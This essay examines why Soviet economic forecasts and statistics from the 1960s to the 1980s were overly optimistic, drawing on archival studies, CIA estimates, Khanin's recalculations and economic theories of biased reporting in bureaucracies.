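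The gas forecast was too high, although Melnikov's group had the material for a better one. The group estimated that the reserves already explored could support output of about 400 billion cubic metres a year. Most of that gas lay in remote parts of Asia without pipelines, so they thought the country could not reach this level before the end of the 1970s. Reaching 500 billion by 1980 would have required new discoveries and a very fast build-up in the far north. The cautious estimate was much closer to the result than the headline figure.

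The group expected the country to produce 950 million tons of oil in 2000, including 550 million from Western Siberia. They took the national figure from the oil ministry, which would receive the investment needed to produce it. This is the conflict of interest that Bestuzhev-Lada describes, although the ministry also knew more about oil than anyone else. The group said that reaching the figure would require more than twice as much exploratory drilling as in 1971–75, to replace the reserves being used up, and new techniques that could recover at least 60 per cent of the oil in a field. They also warned that the older fields in the Volga-Urals region and the Caucasus, which then supplied over three-quarters of the country's oil, would keep running down.

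The leadership decided to develop Western Siberia as fast as possible because it wanted to catch up with the United States and had promised more oil to its allies in Eastern Europe. The region produced 31.4 million tons in 1970, well above the planned 20 to 25 million, and its output grew 5.5 times between 1972 and 1981. The decision agreed with the forecast, and the archives show that the report reached the Central Committee's staff. But Bodrova and Kalinov do not show that it changed anyone's mind, and the leaders had their own reasons to want more oil. The historian Slavkina has modelled the effects of a delay and concludes that the country's energy supply would have suffered badly.

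By 1981 the planners were asking for much less growth in oil output, 17 to 42 million tons over the next five years after an increase of 112 million in the previous five. Even so, the industry missed its plan for oil and gas condensate every year from 1982. Geologists were not finding enough new oil to replace what was being produced. Crews missed their drilling plans, largely because nobody had prepared the new fields in time, and some imported equipment did not arrive. The older wells yielded less oil and more water. The historian Igolkin calls the methods of extraction "barbaric" and says that producers, following orders, opened fields without thinking about what condition they would be in five or ten years later.

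Melnikov's group had named the replacement of reserves as a condition in 1969. The leaders got the output they wanted for 1980 but did not ensure that reserves would be replaced in the years after. Planning from the achieved level made this mistake easy. This way of planning is especially harmful in an oil field, where every ton produced this year raises next year's target and leaves less oil to meet it. In May 1985 the Council of Ministers formally recorded that the industry's position had worsened. Most of the shortfall was in the Tyumen region of Western Siberia, where the state had pushed hardest for growth.

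## What happened to statistics and warnings that contradicted the plan?

Gosplan planned from the achieved level, so it had to know what the country had actually achieved. Its planners and the scientists who wrote the twenty-year forecasts started from the Central Statistical Administration's figures. If those figures were wrong, even an honest forecaster who extended them would be wrong.

Suppose industrial output is growing by 3 per cent a year, but the official figure is 5 per cent. A forecaster who trusts the official figure expects output to rise from 100 to 208 over fifteen years. It actually reaches 156, so the forecast is a third too high. If the statisticians had made the same error for the previous fifteen years, the starting level was also a third too high, and the two errors together put the forecast 78 per cent above the true level. The forecaster may never find out, because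 the same statisticians will report that output rose to 208.

### Why official growth nearly always met the plan

American analysts looked for this kind of error by comparing the Soviet Union's annual plans with its reported results. According to the CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980), official industrial growth fell short of the plan in only four of the twenty years from 1960 to 1979. Over the same period, output of nine key products missed the plan more than 46 per cent of the time.

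The contrast between total output and individual products is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most products usually finish slightly above plan and their bad years don't coincide, the total will miss less often than its parts. The results for particular periods are harder to explain this way. In 1977 industry officially grew by 5.7 per cent against a plan of 5.6, and all but two industrial ministries fulfilled their plans, yet more than two-thirds of the individual products with reported output fell short. Under the 1966–70 plan, industry officially grew by the full 50 per cent required, but the economist Gregory Grossman found that only four of 37 key products reached their targets, and two of those four were measured in rubles. The typical product reached 83 per cent of its target.

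The CIA analysts attributed the discrepancy to how the two figures were calculated. Gosplan built its plans mainly from physical quantities, such as tons of steel and numbers of tractors, and then worked out a growth rate for the total. The statistical administration added up the ruble value of output that enterprises reported. Officials strictly controlled the prices of existing products, but factories had considerable influence over the prices of new ones.

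Suppose a factory made 1,000 pumps last year at 100 rubles each and has to increase its output by 5 per cent. It changes the casing, calls the result a new model, gets a price of 110 rubles approved and stops making the old pump. It then makes 960 of the new pumps, which raises its output from 100,000 rubles to 105,600. The factory has exceeded its plan while making 4 per cent fewer pumps. Statisticians were supposed to value output in constant prices, but they had no old price for the new model, so they counted the price rise as growth.

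Double-counting added to the problem. The value of coking coal appeared in the coal industry's output, again in the value of the steel made with it, and again in the output of any factory that used the steel. This does not distort growth as long as the amount of double-counting stays the same, but it increased when the government moved building work into factories, because cement that had once gone straight to building sites now passed through a plant making concrete panels. The effect was probably small. A study of Western economies put it at about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, though Soviet industry used more materials and may have had a larger bias. The CIA analysts considered hidden price rises the main cause.

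Officials invented some reports. According to the Hoover Institution, local officials in Penza province in the late 1950s reported a factory as finished when construction was far behind schedule. For more than a year, they sent Moscow output figures for the unfinished plant. This one case cannot show how common such false reporting was.

To get around the ruble figures, the CIA analysts built their own index, mostly from physical quantities. It showed industry growing 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the official index did, depending on the period, and meeting the annual plan only in 1967, 1970 and 1973. The gaps were largest in industries with many new products. In 1966–70 machinery output grew by 11.7 per cent a year on the official index but by only 7 per cent on the CIA index, or by 74 per cent and 40 per cent respectively over the five years.

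The American index used Soviet data on physical output, so padded tonnages inflated it, but it also understated output because a count of machines misses real improvements in their quality.

Almost everyone involved gained from the inflated figures. Managers received bonuses, workers' wage funds depended on fulfilling the plan, and the ministries answered for the same totals as their factories. The leadership could complain about particular shortages and still publish an impressive overall figure. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison, 2002) calls this a strong case of Goodhart's law, which holds that an indicator becomes distorted once someone uses it to control behaviour.

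### Khanin's alternative estimates

Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist, tried to correct the figures from inside the country. He published an article on his alternative estimates for industry in an Academy of Sciences journal in 1981, but reached a wide audience only in February 1987, under Gorbachev, when the literary monthly *Novyi mir* printed "Lukavaya tsifra" ("The Crafty Figure"), which he wrote with the journalist Vasilii Seliunin. According to official statistics, national income grew about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, but Khanin and Seliunin estimated that it grew six- or sevenfold. The official figure implies average growth of 8.2 per cent a year, and theirs 3.2 to 3.5 per cent.

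Khanin made several alternative estimates instead of depending on a single index. He and Fomin later took the same general approach to other economies, using indicators in physical units and analogies between economies. Physical indicators help because a factory can raise the price of a pump without using more electricity or sending more freight by rail. If estimates made in different ways agree with one another but not with the official series, the official series is probably wrong.

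Harrison sets Khanin's growth rates beside the official ones and the CIA's later estimates for the whole economy:

| Period | Official (per cent a year) | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The first two columns of growth rates cover material production and leave out most services, which the CIA included, so small differences between Khanin's estimates and the CIA's mean little. The official rates also differ by a few tenths of a point from other official series. From 1960 onwards, Khanin's and the CIA's estimates are both well below the official rates, usually by two points or more.

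An economist in 1970 who extended the official growth rate of the previous five years would have expected national income to triple by 1985. On the official figures it rose by 92 per cent. Extending Khanin's rate for the same five years would have given a forecast rise of 83 per cent, and by Khanin's count the actual rise was 27 per cent. Better data would have made the forecast much lower, but still far too high, because a simple extrapolation could not allow for the economy slowing down.

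Other economists had reservations about Khanin's work. Harrison calls him probably the most original of the Soviet critics but objects to his preference for economic intuition over elaborate calculation. Harrison thinks that people in the debates of the late 1980s tended to believe an estimate because it was low, which encouraged other critics to go lower still. He prefers the CIA's series because other economists could check how the agency had made it. However, Khanin's growth rate for the 1950s is two points above the CIA's, so he was not always the more pessimistic.

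Physical indicators also have a weakness that no method removes. HSE's *Lost in Recalculation* explains that they reflect products less accurately as the products become more complex. Counting tons works well for coal and oil, but an economy that switches from heavy machines to better, lighter ones can appear to stagnate. Soviet economists also disputed Khanin's figures, and in 1991 he was still answering a critic in *Otvet opponentu* ("Reply to an Opponent"). These objections affect the size of the correction more than its direction. Harrison himself uses figures far below the official ones and notes that even Soviet statisticians agreed that growth had slowed remarkably.

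### Figures that stayed out of print

Soviet police had shot statisticians over the 1937 census. By the 1970s the authorities withheld unwelcome figures instead. Infant mortality rose from about 23 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to about 28 in 1974, after which the statistical administration did not publish the rate again until the late 1980s. Part of the rise may have come from better registration of deaths in Central Asia, but readers could not judge that without the data.

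Harvest figures disappeared later. The government published the poor grain harvest of 1979, 179 million tonnes, which was 48 million below target according to NATO's *USSR and Eastern Europe* (1980). In October 1980, with another bad harvest coming in, Gosplan's chairman was not expected to give the Supreme Soviet a precise figure, according to the press report *Kremlin concedes economic failures*. The government then withheld the total from 1981 until the mid-1980s.

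The statistical administration went on collecting such data, so the top leadership could ask for it. People below that level saw much less, even in classified sources. Treml, in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process*, examined about 25 classified statistical handbooks, most from the 1970s and 1980s, and found them disappointing. They gave more detail on industry than the published handbooks, including the output of railway wagons, but had nothing on defence plants or even on civilian ships and aircraft. An economist with a security clearance could therefore still lack data for a large part of the economy he was supposed to forecast.

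Soviet researchers could also read foreign work on their own country, if they had permission. Libraries kept it in closed collections, and the largest, at the Lenin Library in Moscow, had 3,700 authorised readers in 1974. A secret department of the Progress publishing house issued restricted translations of Western authors such as Herman Kahn to between 200 and 500 officials and institutions. But economists could cite only figures that the statistical authorities had published or approved, even when they knew those figures were wrong.

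Seliunin seems to have found a way around this rule before he worked with Khanin. In June 1981 Michael Alexeev, an economist in the West, estimated that Soviet drivers were diverting 4.3 million tons of state petrol a year into private cars. That October Seliunin wrote in a Moscow newspaper that "according to expert opinion" the figure was about four million. Treml thinks Seliunin took it from Alexeev, directly or indirectly.

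### Aganbegyan's assessment, 1965

In a confidential assessment in the summer of 1965, Abel Aganbegyan, a Novosibirsk economist who later advised Gorbachev, said that Soviet growth was slowing while the American economy was doing well, and that housing, farming, services and shops were badly behind. He blamed military spending, extreme centralisation and a lack of democracy in economic decisions. According to Treml, he told a closed meeting of editors in Leningrad that the official statistics were "absurd" and "lies", and that the CIA's assessment was "absolutely accurate".

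The evidence for this talk is thin. Treml quotes it from a 1982 anthology of uncensored Soviet writing, not from an official record, and accounts differ on whether Aganbegyan spoke in June or July. His estimate that defence occupied 30 to 40 million of a working population of 100 million is also hard to believe. That share is roughly three times NATO's later estimate of the share of national product that went to defence. He may have been guessing, since economists like him had no access to the military figures.

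His known audience was editors, and nothing shows that a member of the Politburo read what he said. That September, the government announced an economic reform that gave enterprises somewhat more freedom and made profit more important. Officials had been discussing such a change for years, so the reform cannot be credited to the talk. The CIA (1965) expected it to improve management slightly but not to bring the sharp rise in performance that the economy needed. Harrison finds no strong evidence that the reform raised growth.

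Aganbegyan's career did not suffer, and he went on warning the leadership through official channels. In *Reforming The Cold War State*, Feygin (2017) describes a 1974 letter he found in the archives, in which Aganbegyan and three other heads of economic institutes told Brezhnev that growth in industrial output had fallen from 10 per cent in 1968 to 6.5 per cent in 1971. They also explained that reforms kept failing because each proposal went to a commission under Gosplan, whose members, including representatives of the big industries, settled it by compromise. The four economists asked Brezhnev to give the job to a special body within the Politburo. Gosplan responded in a report to Kosygin, the prime minister, calling some of their ideas "controversial or unacceptable" and defending the commission as effective.

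Brezhnev had received a similar warning from a more powerful man, Andropov, then head of the KGB. In a 1968 letter to Brezhnev and the Politburo, Andropov wrote that faster growth had not made people better off and that the United States was pulling ahead in technology and management. He wanted senior leaders and scientists to form a commission and prepare more radical measures. Officials found the letter in a locked drawer when they cleared Brezhnev's desk after his death in 1982.

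### The Kirillin report, 1979

Vladimir Kirillin was a deputy prime minister and head of the State Committee for Science and Technology, one of the two bodies behind the Comprehensive Programme. Even he could not get statistics released. In 1978 he and the president of the Academy of Sciences asked the Central Committee to let Soviet scientists share closed energy data with foreign colleagues at an international research institute in Austria. They warned that foreigners would otherwise model the Soviet economy with their own figures and make mistakes. According to Feygin, the request was thoroughly rejected.

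Historians attribute a 1979 government report on the state of the economy to a commission under Kirillin. The Hoover Institution describes a top-secret, 126-page report that the government delivered to the party leadership in December 1979. Its article does not mention Kirillin or a commission, so only the date and subject suggest that this is the same report.

The report told the leaders that the economy would go on stagnating without reform and might start to shrink. It found an enormous gap between Soviet performance and that of the United States and Japan. About 5 million jobs were vacant, mostly because industry was concentrated in the European republics, where birth rates were low, while the population was growing quickly in the Muslim republics. The ministries were also short of 72,000 engineers. Some proposed remedies were modest, such as part-time work, hourly pay and seasonal jobs,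 which the report recommended because they worked in America. Others continued existing policy, such as further investment in the machine-building industry.

The leadership responded with piecemeal changes. Kirillin left the government in January 1980, but it is not clear that the report was the reason. The evidence is better than for 1965, because the document survives in the party's archives and its recipients are known. There is less evidence about what happened next, since the Hoover article quotes no minutes of a discussion.

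### What the leaders knew

The leaders could tell without a secret report that 1979 had gone badly. NATO's economists noted from published figures that industry had grown by 3.4 per cent instead of the planned 5.7, and that builders had completed less housing than in any year since 1968. In November, a month before the report arrived, Brezhnev himself told the Central Committee that soap, nappies, bread and milk were in short supply.

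Soviet leaders were probably less sure how bad the long-term position was. The official growth rate for the late 1970s was 4.2 per cent a year, which suggested that the economy was sluggish but reform could wait. Khanin's estimate was 1 per cent, which would mean growth had almost stopped. More accurate estimates were available, according to a Moscow economist who told Treml that the Central Committee's science department had translated and circulated the CIA's growth rates from the late 1960s. This is one person's recollection, and another of Treml's informants thought most older Politburo members would not have read such translations, though their younger staff did.

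Leaders sometimes acted on bad news. In December 1977 military intelligence sent the Central Committee a translation of a CIA study predicting that Soviet oil output would soon level off and then fall. The party secretary Dolgikh had two officials read it, and their signatures are on the file. Investment in oil and gas rose significantly from about 1978. Treml thinks the study helped cause this, and the timing fits, although Melnikov's group had already warned about oil reserves in 1969. In this case the remedy was to give a favoured industry more money, which its ministry welcomed.

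Reforms that took power away from the ministries were much harder to carry out. Feygin says the planning decree of July 1979, which had made the Comprehensive Programme compulsory, collapsed almost immediately because the ministries and planning agencies resisted it. In August 1979 the Politburo counted 369 of its own decisions that nobody had yet carried out, including two from 1969.

Ignorance therefore explains some of the leaders' complacency about the economy's growth rate, but not their failure to deal with problems they already understood. According to the Hoover article, they knew about the imbalance in birth rates for most of the 1970s. Throughout that time, the state kept building factories in the republics that were running out of workers.

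## Why do honest officials write optimistic forecasts?

Fear of the police may explain why Soviet statisticians inflated the 1939 census, but it explains much less about the 1970s, when a forecaster with bad news usually risked his job or his right to publish, not his life. Forecasts also lean towards optimism in offices where nobody is afraid, and American economists began working out why in the 1960s. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) defined a "bureau" as a large organisation whose staff depend on their superiors for promotion and whose output has no market price. His examples included the Soviet central planning agency, the US State Department and the University of California. He assumed that officials follow their own interests at least part of the time, though some are also loyal to a cause, an organisation or their country.

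In most of these theories nobody has to tell an outright lie, and in some of them the forecast comes out too gloomy.

### Warnings that pass through many hands

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, compared a hierarchy to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. According to Haeffele and Hobson's Econlib article, he thought that errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and that complicated messages suffer most. In 1967 another economist, Oliver Williamson, put a similar idea into a formula. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) illustrates it with two steps. If 90 per cent of a message survives the first step and 95 per cent of that survives the second, 85.5 per cent arrives. Williamson also cited an experiment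 in which eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last one drew a cat.

Careless copying should make a forecast too gloomy about as often as too hopeful. To make it reliably optimistic, most of the officials who pass it up the chain have to change it in the same direction. Downs thought they often do. He wrote that distortions tend to accumulate as the number of levels rises, and that the people at the top may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

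For example, an engineer puts the chance that a new pipeline will fail within ten years at 10 per cent, and his estimate passes through four officials before it reaches the minister. Each official has seen subordinates exaggerate problems to get more money, so each cuts the figure by a quarter. It falls to 7.5 per cent, then 5.6, then 4.2, and the minister reads 3.2. All four may have acted in good faith, but they have corrected four times for the same exaggeration, and this engineer may not have exaggerated at all.

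A minister who knew that every level cuts the risk by a quarter could recover the original estimate. Four such cuts leave 31.6 per cent of the original figure, so he would divide the reported 3.2 per cent by 0.316 and get about 10 per cent. But this works only if he knows the size of the cuts and they are the same in every report. If two of the four officials had cut the risk by half instead, he would have read 1.4 per cent and corrected it to 4.4 per cent. If another chain of officials passed on a true risk of 3 per cent unchanged, he would correct it to 9.5 per cent and might spend a lot of money repairing a sound pipeline.

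Economists disagree about whether the losses have to accumulate. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could hold them down. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. They are right about messages that can only be passed from person to person, but a minister can also send an inspector to look at the pipeline. Downs thought top officials needed such duplicate channels, even though they look wasteful, to find out how much the official channel distorts. Stalin used them extensively. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2005) describes separate hierarchies for planning, auditing, finance and contracts, all reporting on the same factories. Inspectors are much less useful for checking a forecast, because they can't count the coal a mine will produce fifteen years from now.

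The Soviet evidence for filtering is fairly good. Bestuzhev-Lada's account of each level of management softening papers closely matches the theory, though he thought the officials were protecting themselves. The bluntest warnings on record also tended to bypass these levels. Andropov wrote directly to Brezhnev and the Politburo in 1968, and four heads of economic institutes wrote directly to Brezhnev in 1974. But these were prominent men, who may have been blunt because they felt safe rather than because their letters bypassed management. Filtering was also incomplete, since department heads in the Ukrainian Gosplan told their superiors frankly about bad water and poor housing.

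### When the reader knows that the writer is biased

The four officials cut the pipeline figure without considering how the minister would interpret it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when each side takes the other's reasoning into account. In its model, an expert knows something that a decision maker does not, and the two want somewhat different decisions. The expert can say anything without penalty, but the decision maker knows about the bias. The paper proves that the expert will in effect report only which range the truth lies in. There can be many narrow ranges when the two want nearly the same thing, but there are few or none when they want very different things.

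The standard example uses a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the scale measures how much coal a new field will produce, and every value is equally likely. The leader wants his investment to match the true value, but the director of the forecasting institute is keen on the field and wants him to invest 0.1 more. Each of them dislikes a decision in proportion to the square of its distance from the investment they prefer, as in Columbia University lecture notes on the model.

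Exact reports quickly become unreliable. If the leader took them at face value, a director who found a true value of 0.4 would write 0.5. The leader would learn to subtract 0.1, so the director would write 0.6, and eventually the leader could learn nothing from the numbers.

Suppose instead that the director only ever writes "poor" or "good", with the dividing line at some point *c*. When the leader reads "poor", he knows that the truth lies between 0 and *c*, so he invests the middle value, *c*/2. When he reads "good", he invests the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. A director who finds that the truth is exactly *c* must not care which word he uses, because otherwise directors with values just beside the line would switch words and the line would move. He wants an investment of *c* + 0.1, so this has to lie halfway between the two investments on offer. The halfway point is *c*/2 +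 0.25, which gives:

*c* + 0.1 = *c*/2 + 0.25

*c*/2 = 0.15

*c* = 0.3

The leader therefore invests 0.15 when he reads "poor" and 0.65 when he reads "good". A director at the line between the two reports wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

The scale has no room for a third word. By the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 in this example. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit. With three, even if the lowest had almost no length, the other two would need about 0.4 and 0.8, which total more than the scale's length of 1. More generally, the line between "poor" and "good" falls at 0.5 minus twice the bias. When the bias is 0.25, the line is at zero, so the director calls every field good and the leader learns nothing.

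Even with the smaller bias, "good" covers 70 per cent of the scale and so conveys very little, whereas "poor" is fairly precise. But the leader is not fooled, because he invests 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the true values. The model therefore explains why forecasts become vague, but not why leaders expect too much coal. That would require somebody to read "good" without allowing for the bias, as a newspaper reader might. The director is also worse off than he would be if the leader could trust exact figures from him. Every investment would then be 0.1 below what the director wanted, whereas now the typical miss is about twice that.

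These results assume that the expert can say anything without penalty and that the reader can't verify it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this case with one in which the reader can verify claims, so that an expert can withhold information but not lie. A report on last month's coal output is close to the verifiable case, because somebody can weigh the coal. A forecast for 1990 written in 1975 is close to the unverifiable one. *Noisy talk*, a later paper on the same example, argues that a little garbling can even help. If the leader knows that a clerk sometimes types "poor" by mistake, he reacts less harshly to the word, and the director becomes more willing to use it.

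Some Soviet behaviour looks like the vagueness the model predicts. Ministries wanted lower targets than Gosplan did, and they fought to keep their submitted plans as general as possible. Gregory and Harrison quote a Gosplan complaint from April 1933 that ministry plans "suffered from such incompleteness that it is impossible to use them". Ministries also had a simpler motive, since a vague plan left them free to run their factories as they liked. Bestuzhev-Lada's "froth" fits the prediction too, but he attributed it to fear of punishment. Nothing shows that Soviet leaders discounted forecasts as carefully as the leader in the model does.

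### Agreeing with the boss

A manager needs to know whether his forecaster is doing any work. He cannot wait fifteen years to see whether a long-range forecast was right, but he can compare it with his own impression. This is a reasonable check, because two people who have both studied the steel industry should reach similar figures, while someone who guessed will often be far off. But Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a forecaster who knows he will be judged this way has a reason to move his figure towards whatever he thinks the manager believes.

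Suppose the forecaster's own work points to 130 million tons of steel, but he has gathered from meetings that his manager expects 150. He might report 142. The manager sees a figure close to his own, takes it as independent confirmation, and becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. In Prendergast's theory, this happens even if the forecaster is not risk-averse. The distortion comes from the incentives used to make him work, so a firm may do better to give up performance pay and accept less effort in return for honest reports.

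The theory requires that managers judge forecasts by their own opinions and that forecasters can guess those opinions. The forecasts need not be optimistic, since a manager who expects a slump will get gloomy ones.

In the best Soviet example, Gosplan proposed its lower pig iron targets of 1931 only once Stalin was ready to hear them. Harrison notes that Stalin demanded complete openness from the people who reported to him, while remaining hard to read himself. That should have made it harder for them to tell him what he wanted to hear, but he had announced his opinion on growth rates to party congresses.

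This incentive is weaker when people can check the forecast while the planner is still in his job. A planner who agreed with his superior's too optimistic forecast of next month's coal deliveries would have looked foolish within weeks, but he had usually retired by the time anyone could check a forecast for 1990.

### Who stays and who leaves

A forecasting office can become optimistic without any of its members changing their minds. For example, an office might have five economists who expect growth of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent a year. Their average forecast, 4 per cent, turns out to be correct. The two most pessimistic economists tire of being called obstructive and take jobs elsewhere. The other three keep reporting what they believe, but the office's average forecast rises to 5 per cent. An investigator who interviewed these three would find no dishonesty, and would miss the pressure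 because the two who experienced it had left.

Downs argued that bureaus prefer to recruit people who already share their goals, because an organisation runs more cheaply when its members agree, and changing adults' deepest goals is risky and expensive. Senior officials also value personal loyalty, because they sometimes have to do things that would embarrass them in public. Neither practice is aimed at forecasts, and they affect forecasts only if people who share the organisation's goals also tend to be hopeful about its plans. That seems likely, since somebody who thinks a canal will be useless is unlikely to apply for a job planning it.

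The Soviet Union carried out this selection by force. Harrison writes that promotion rewarded loyalty, and that purges and the splitting of ministries created the vacancies. Stalin reported that the splits had let him promote "hundreds and thousands of new people" to leading posts. In the late 1920s Gosplan still accused the regions of "self serving projections" that undermined planning. According to Gregory and Harrison, its resistance ended after the purge of 1929 removed those who argued for realistic plans, and regional leaders then arrived in Moscow with grandiose proposals.

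This sequence fits selection, but it would look the same if the remaining planners privately agreed with their former colleagues and were too frightened to say so. The purges also removed enthusiasts such as Strumilin from their posts, so loyalty was not the same as optimism. There is even less evidence for the 1970s. It consists largely of single dismissals such as the one Kushnirsky reported, and nobody has compared the forecasts of planners who left with those of planners who stayed.

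### Forecasts that ask for money

An office's budget often depends on its own forecasts. In the late 1960s William Niskanen proposed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* that bureaucrats try to maximise their budgets. An office that wants a larger budget has reason to overstate the demand for its services and the benefits of its projects, and to understate their costs. In Niskanen's theory the office gets away with this because it knows more than the politicians who fund it. Critics replied that he made politicians too passive, since they can investigate, compare offices or refuse funding.

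Calculations do not prevent optimistic forecasts. Stockfisch (1976), in *Analysis of Bureaucratic Behavior*, observed that officials discover they can control a model's results through its input data. The Soviet ministries that calculated their steel "requirements" from their own requests had also learned to do this.

Two careers recounted by Gregory and Harrison suggest that an official's post influenced his views more than his character did. Ordzhonikidze led the fight against disloyal managers while he ran the party's control commission, then defended them ardently once he was minister of heavy industry. Kaganovich stood up for the general interest as head of the party's transport committee, but began to demand more rails and investment as soon as he became transport minister. Selection cannot explain the difference, because each man changed his position when he changed posts. Both may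 have been sincere, since a new transport minister hears every day about what his railway lacks and seldom about shortages elsewhere.

Leaders at the centre were unhappy with the results. At a meeting in 1947, Stalin complained that "our dear fantasists design only new factories and inflate construction". In the crisis years of 1931–32 and 1936–37, more than 15 per cent of investment went into adding to the stock of unfinished building work. We would expect this if planners had approved too many projects on optimistic cost estimates, but many projects on the official lists had no cost estimate at all.

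Optimistic forecasts also help a budget request only if the people who grant it read them. Valery Lazarev and Paul Gregory studied requests for motor vehicles from the leadership's reserve in 1932 and 1933. Some applicants made an economic case, for instance with a note from Gosplan explaining why the plan required the vehicle, and others relied on a powerful patron. Patronage helped predict who got a vehicle, but the economic arguments did not. An applicant who understood this had good reason to find a patron and little reason to exaggerate his economic case.

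### Forecasts that are too low

Soviet managers had a strong incentive to understate what they could produce. The manager of a mine that could produce 100,000 tons of coal might tell his ministry that it could produce 85,000, because the ministry would turn the figure into a target and pay bonuses for beating it. Ministries also based new targets on the previous year's output, which gave managers even more reason to be cautious. The same manager might ask for 1,400 tons of timber for pit props when he needed 1,000. Anyone who used his figures as a forecast would underestimate coal output and overestimate the timber shortage.

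Ministries also understated what they could produce, and in their case the archives contain both sets of figures. Gregory and Harrison report that ministries often proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly imposing tougher ones on their own factories. A ministry that believed the modest figure would have had no reason to do this, so the practice is better evidence of deliberate understatement than any comparison with actual output.

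*Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) describes planning in the 1930s as an exchange of information combined with bargaining (*torg*). The ministry of heavy industry prepared its 1934 plan in 13 phases and its 1939 plan in 19, and in each phase its branches had to supply figures that might count against them later.

Superiors knew that complaints about a plan were part of bargaining, but they could not simply ignore them. Harrison points out that superiors had better general knowledge while subordinates knew local conditions, and that plans often did contain mistakes. When a mine director said his target was impossible, he was sometimes right. Harrison adds that subordinates preferred to call a plan too ambitious, while their superiors preferred to hear that it was too modest.

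The direction of the bias therefore depends on what somebody will use the forecast for:

| What the figure will decide | Safer error for its author | Soviet example |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own output target | Too low | Ministries' proposals to Gosplan |
| The author's supplies | Needs too high | Factories' requests for materials |
| Whether the author's project gets money | Benefits too high, costs too low | Regional leaders' investment plans |
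| What a superior thinks of the author | Close to the superior's own view | Gosplan's proposed cuts of 1931 |
| How a superior judges somebody else | Little reason to err either way | Gosplan's reports on the ministries |

Harrison's work on Soviet inventions provides a good test because the technology stays the same while the use of the forecast changes. Inventors competed to promise more and lobbied for more ambitious plans when the state was offering money for research. That enthusiasm disappeared when a plan required factories to put a known invention into production, because the factories would have had to deliver what the inventors had promised.

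The same rule explains how one ministry could be too cautious about next year and too hopeful about the distant future. It kept its forecast for next year low because that figure would become its target. It could use a high forecast for twenty years ahead to argue for investment now, and some other minister would probably be held responsible for it. The oil ministry's forecast of 950 million tons for the year 2000 was a long-range forecast of this kind.

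### Soviet errors that fit none of these explanations

The secret police, the NKVD, ran the Gulag labour camps and used prisoners in mining, forestry and construction. Gregory and Harrison report that it predicted fewer prisoners for the third five-year plan (1938 to 1942), just as the first victims of Stalin's Great Terror were arriving. After the war it again planned for smaller camps, and political decisions again filled them. If it had written its forecasts to enlarge its budget, it should have predicted more prisoners. Its officials seem instead to have misjudged what Stalin would do, the kind of decision that Strumilin had thought no planner could forecast.

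The same organisation also made an ordinary mistake in the other direction. In the 1930s its leaders willingly took on building Noril'sk, a mining and metals complex in the Arctic, because they underestimated the risks and difficulties. They had recently finished the White Sea–Baltic Canal on time and within budget, which raised their expectations of what prisoners could build. It became clear only later that the canal had major construction flaws and was too shallow to be of much use.

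## Did forecasters outside the Soviet Union do better?

The officials who ran the Gulag made mistakes without being pressured to. Soviet records alone cannot show how many of the planners' errors also arose without pressure. But American analysts and economists also forecast the Soviet economy, and they had nothing to fear from Gosplan or the censor. If they made the same error as Soviet planners, repression is unlikely to be its main cause.

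### What the CIA expected

In December 1954, CIA analysts completed a forecast of the Soviet economy to 1975, and Noren reprints its conclusions in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance*. For the economy outside farming, they projected the labour force, the capital stock and efficiency separately instead of extending the recent growth rate. For farming, they assumed a level of output and estimated the workers and machinery it would need. They concluded that gross national product (GNP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) would most probably grow by 4.2 to 4.8 per cent a year. They thought 5 per cent or more was unlikely, mainly because of agriculture.

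This forecast proved very accurate. Trachtenberg (2014), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War*, lists the CIA's estimates of actual growth, and the 1990 estimates imply an average of about 4.6 per cent a year between 1955 and 1975. Those estimates come from the same agency that made the forecast, but Khanin's figures, which leave out most services, give about 4.7 per cent.

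In 1956 the analysts also doubted Khrushchev's promise of at least 33 million tons of grain a year from the newly ploughed lands of Kazakhstan and Siberia. They expected 8 to 12 million tons, based on sixteen years of local harvests and on how often Canadian farmers rested similar soil. Khrushchev was counting on 1.1 tons per hectare, slightly more than the land had yielded in 1954, when the weather was unusually good. In the drought of 1955 it yielded 0.43 tons per hectare.

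By the end of the 1950s the CIA had become less cautious. Its director, Allen Dulles, warned in 1958 that Soviet growth was "the most serious challenge" the United States had faced in peacetime, and John F. Kennedy used the issue in his presidential campaign. In June 1960 the CIA forecast that Soviet output would grow by 80 per cent in ten years, but by its later estimates the increase was about 61 per cent. The analysts were probably also starting from inflated figures. In 1967 the CIA estimated growth in 1956–60 at 6.4 per cent a year, but it had lowered that estimate to 5.9 per cent by 1982 and 5.5 per cent by 1990.

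| Forecast made | Period | Forecast growth (per cent a year) | CIA estimate of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | to 1975 | 4.2–4.8 | about 4.6 |
| 1960 | 1960–70 | about 6 | about 4.9 |
| 1977 | the 1980s | 2–3.5 | 1.8 (1981–85) |

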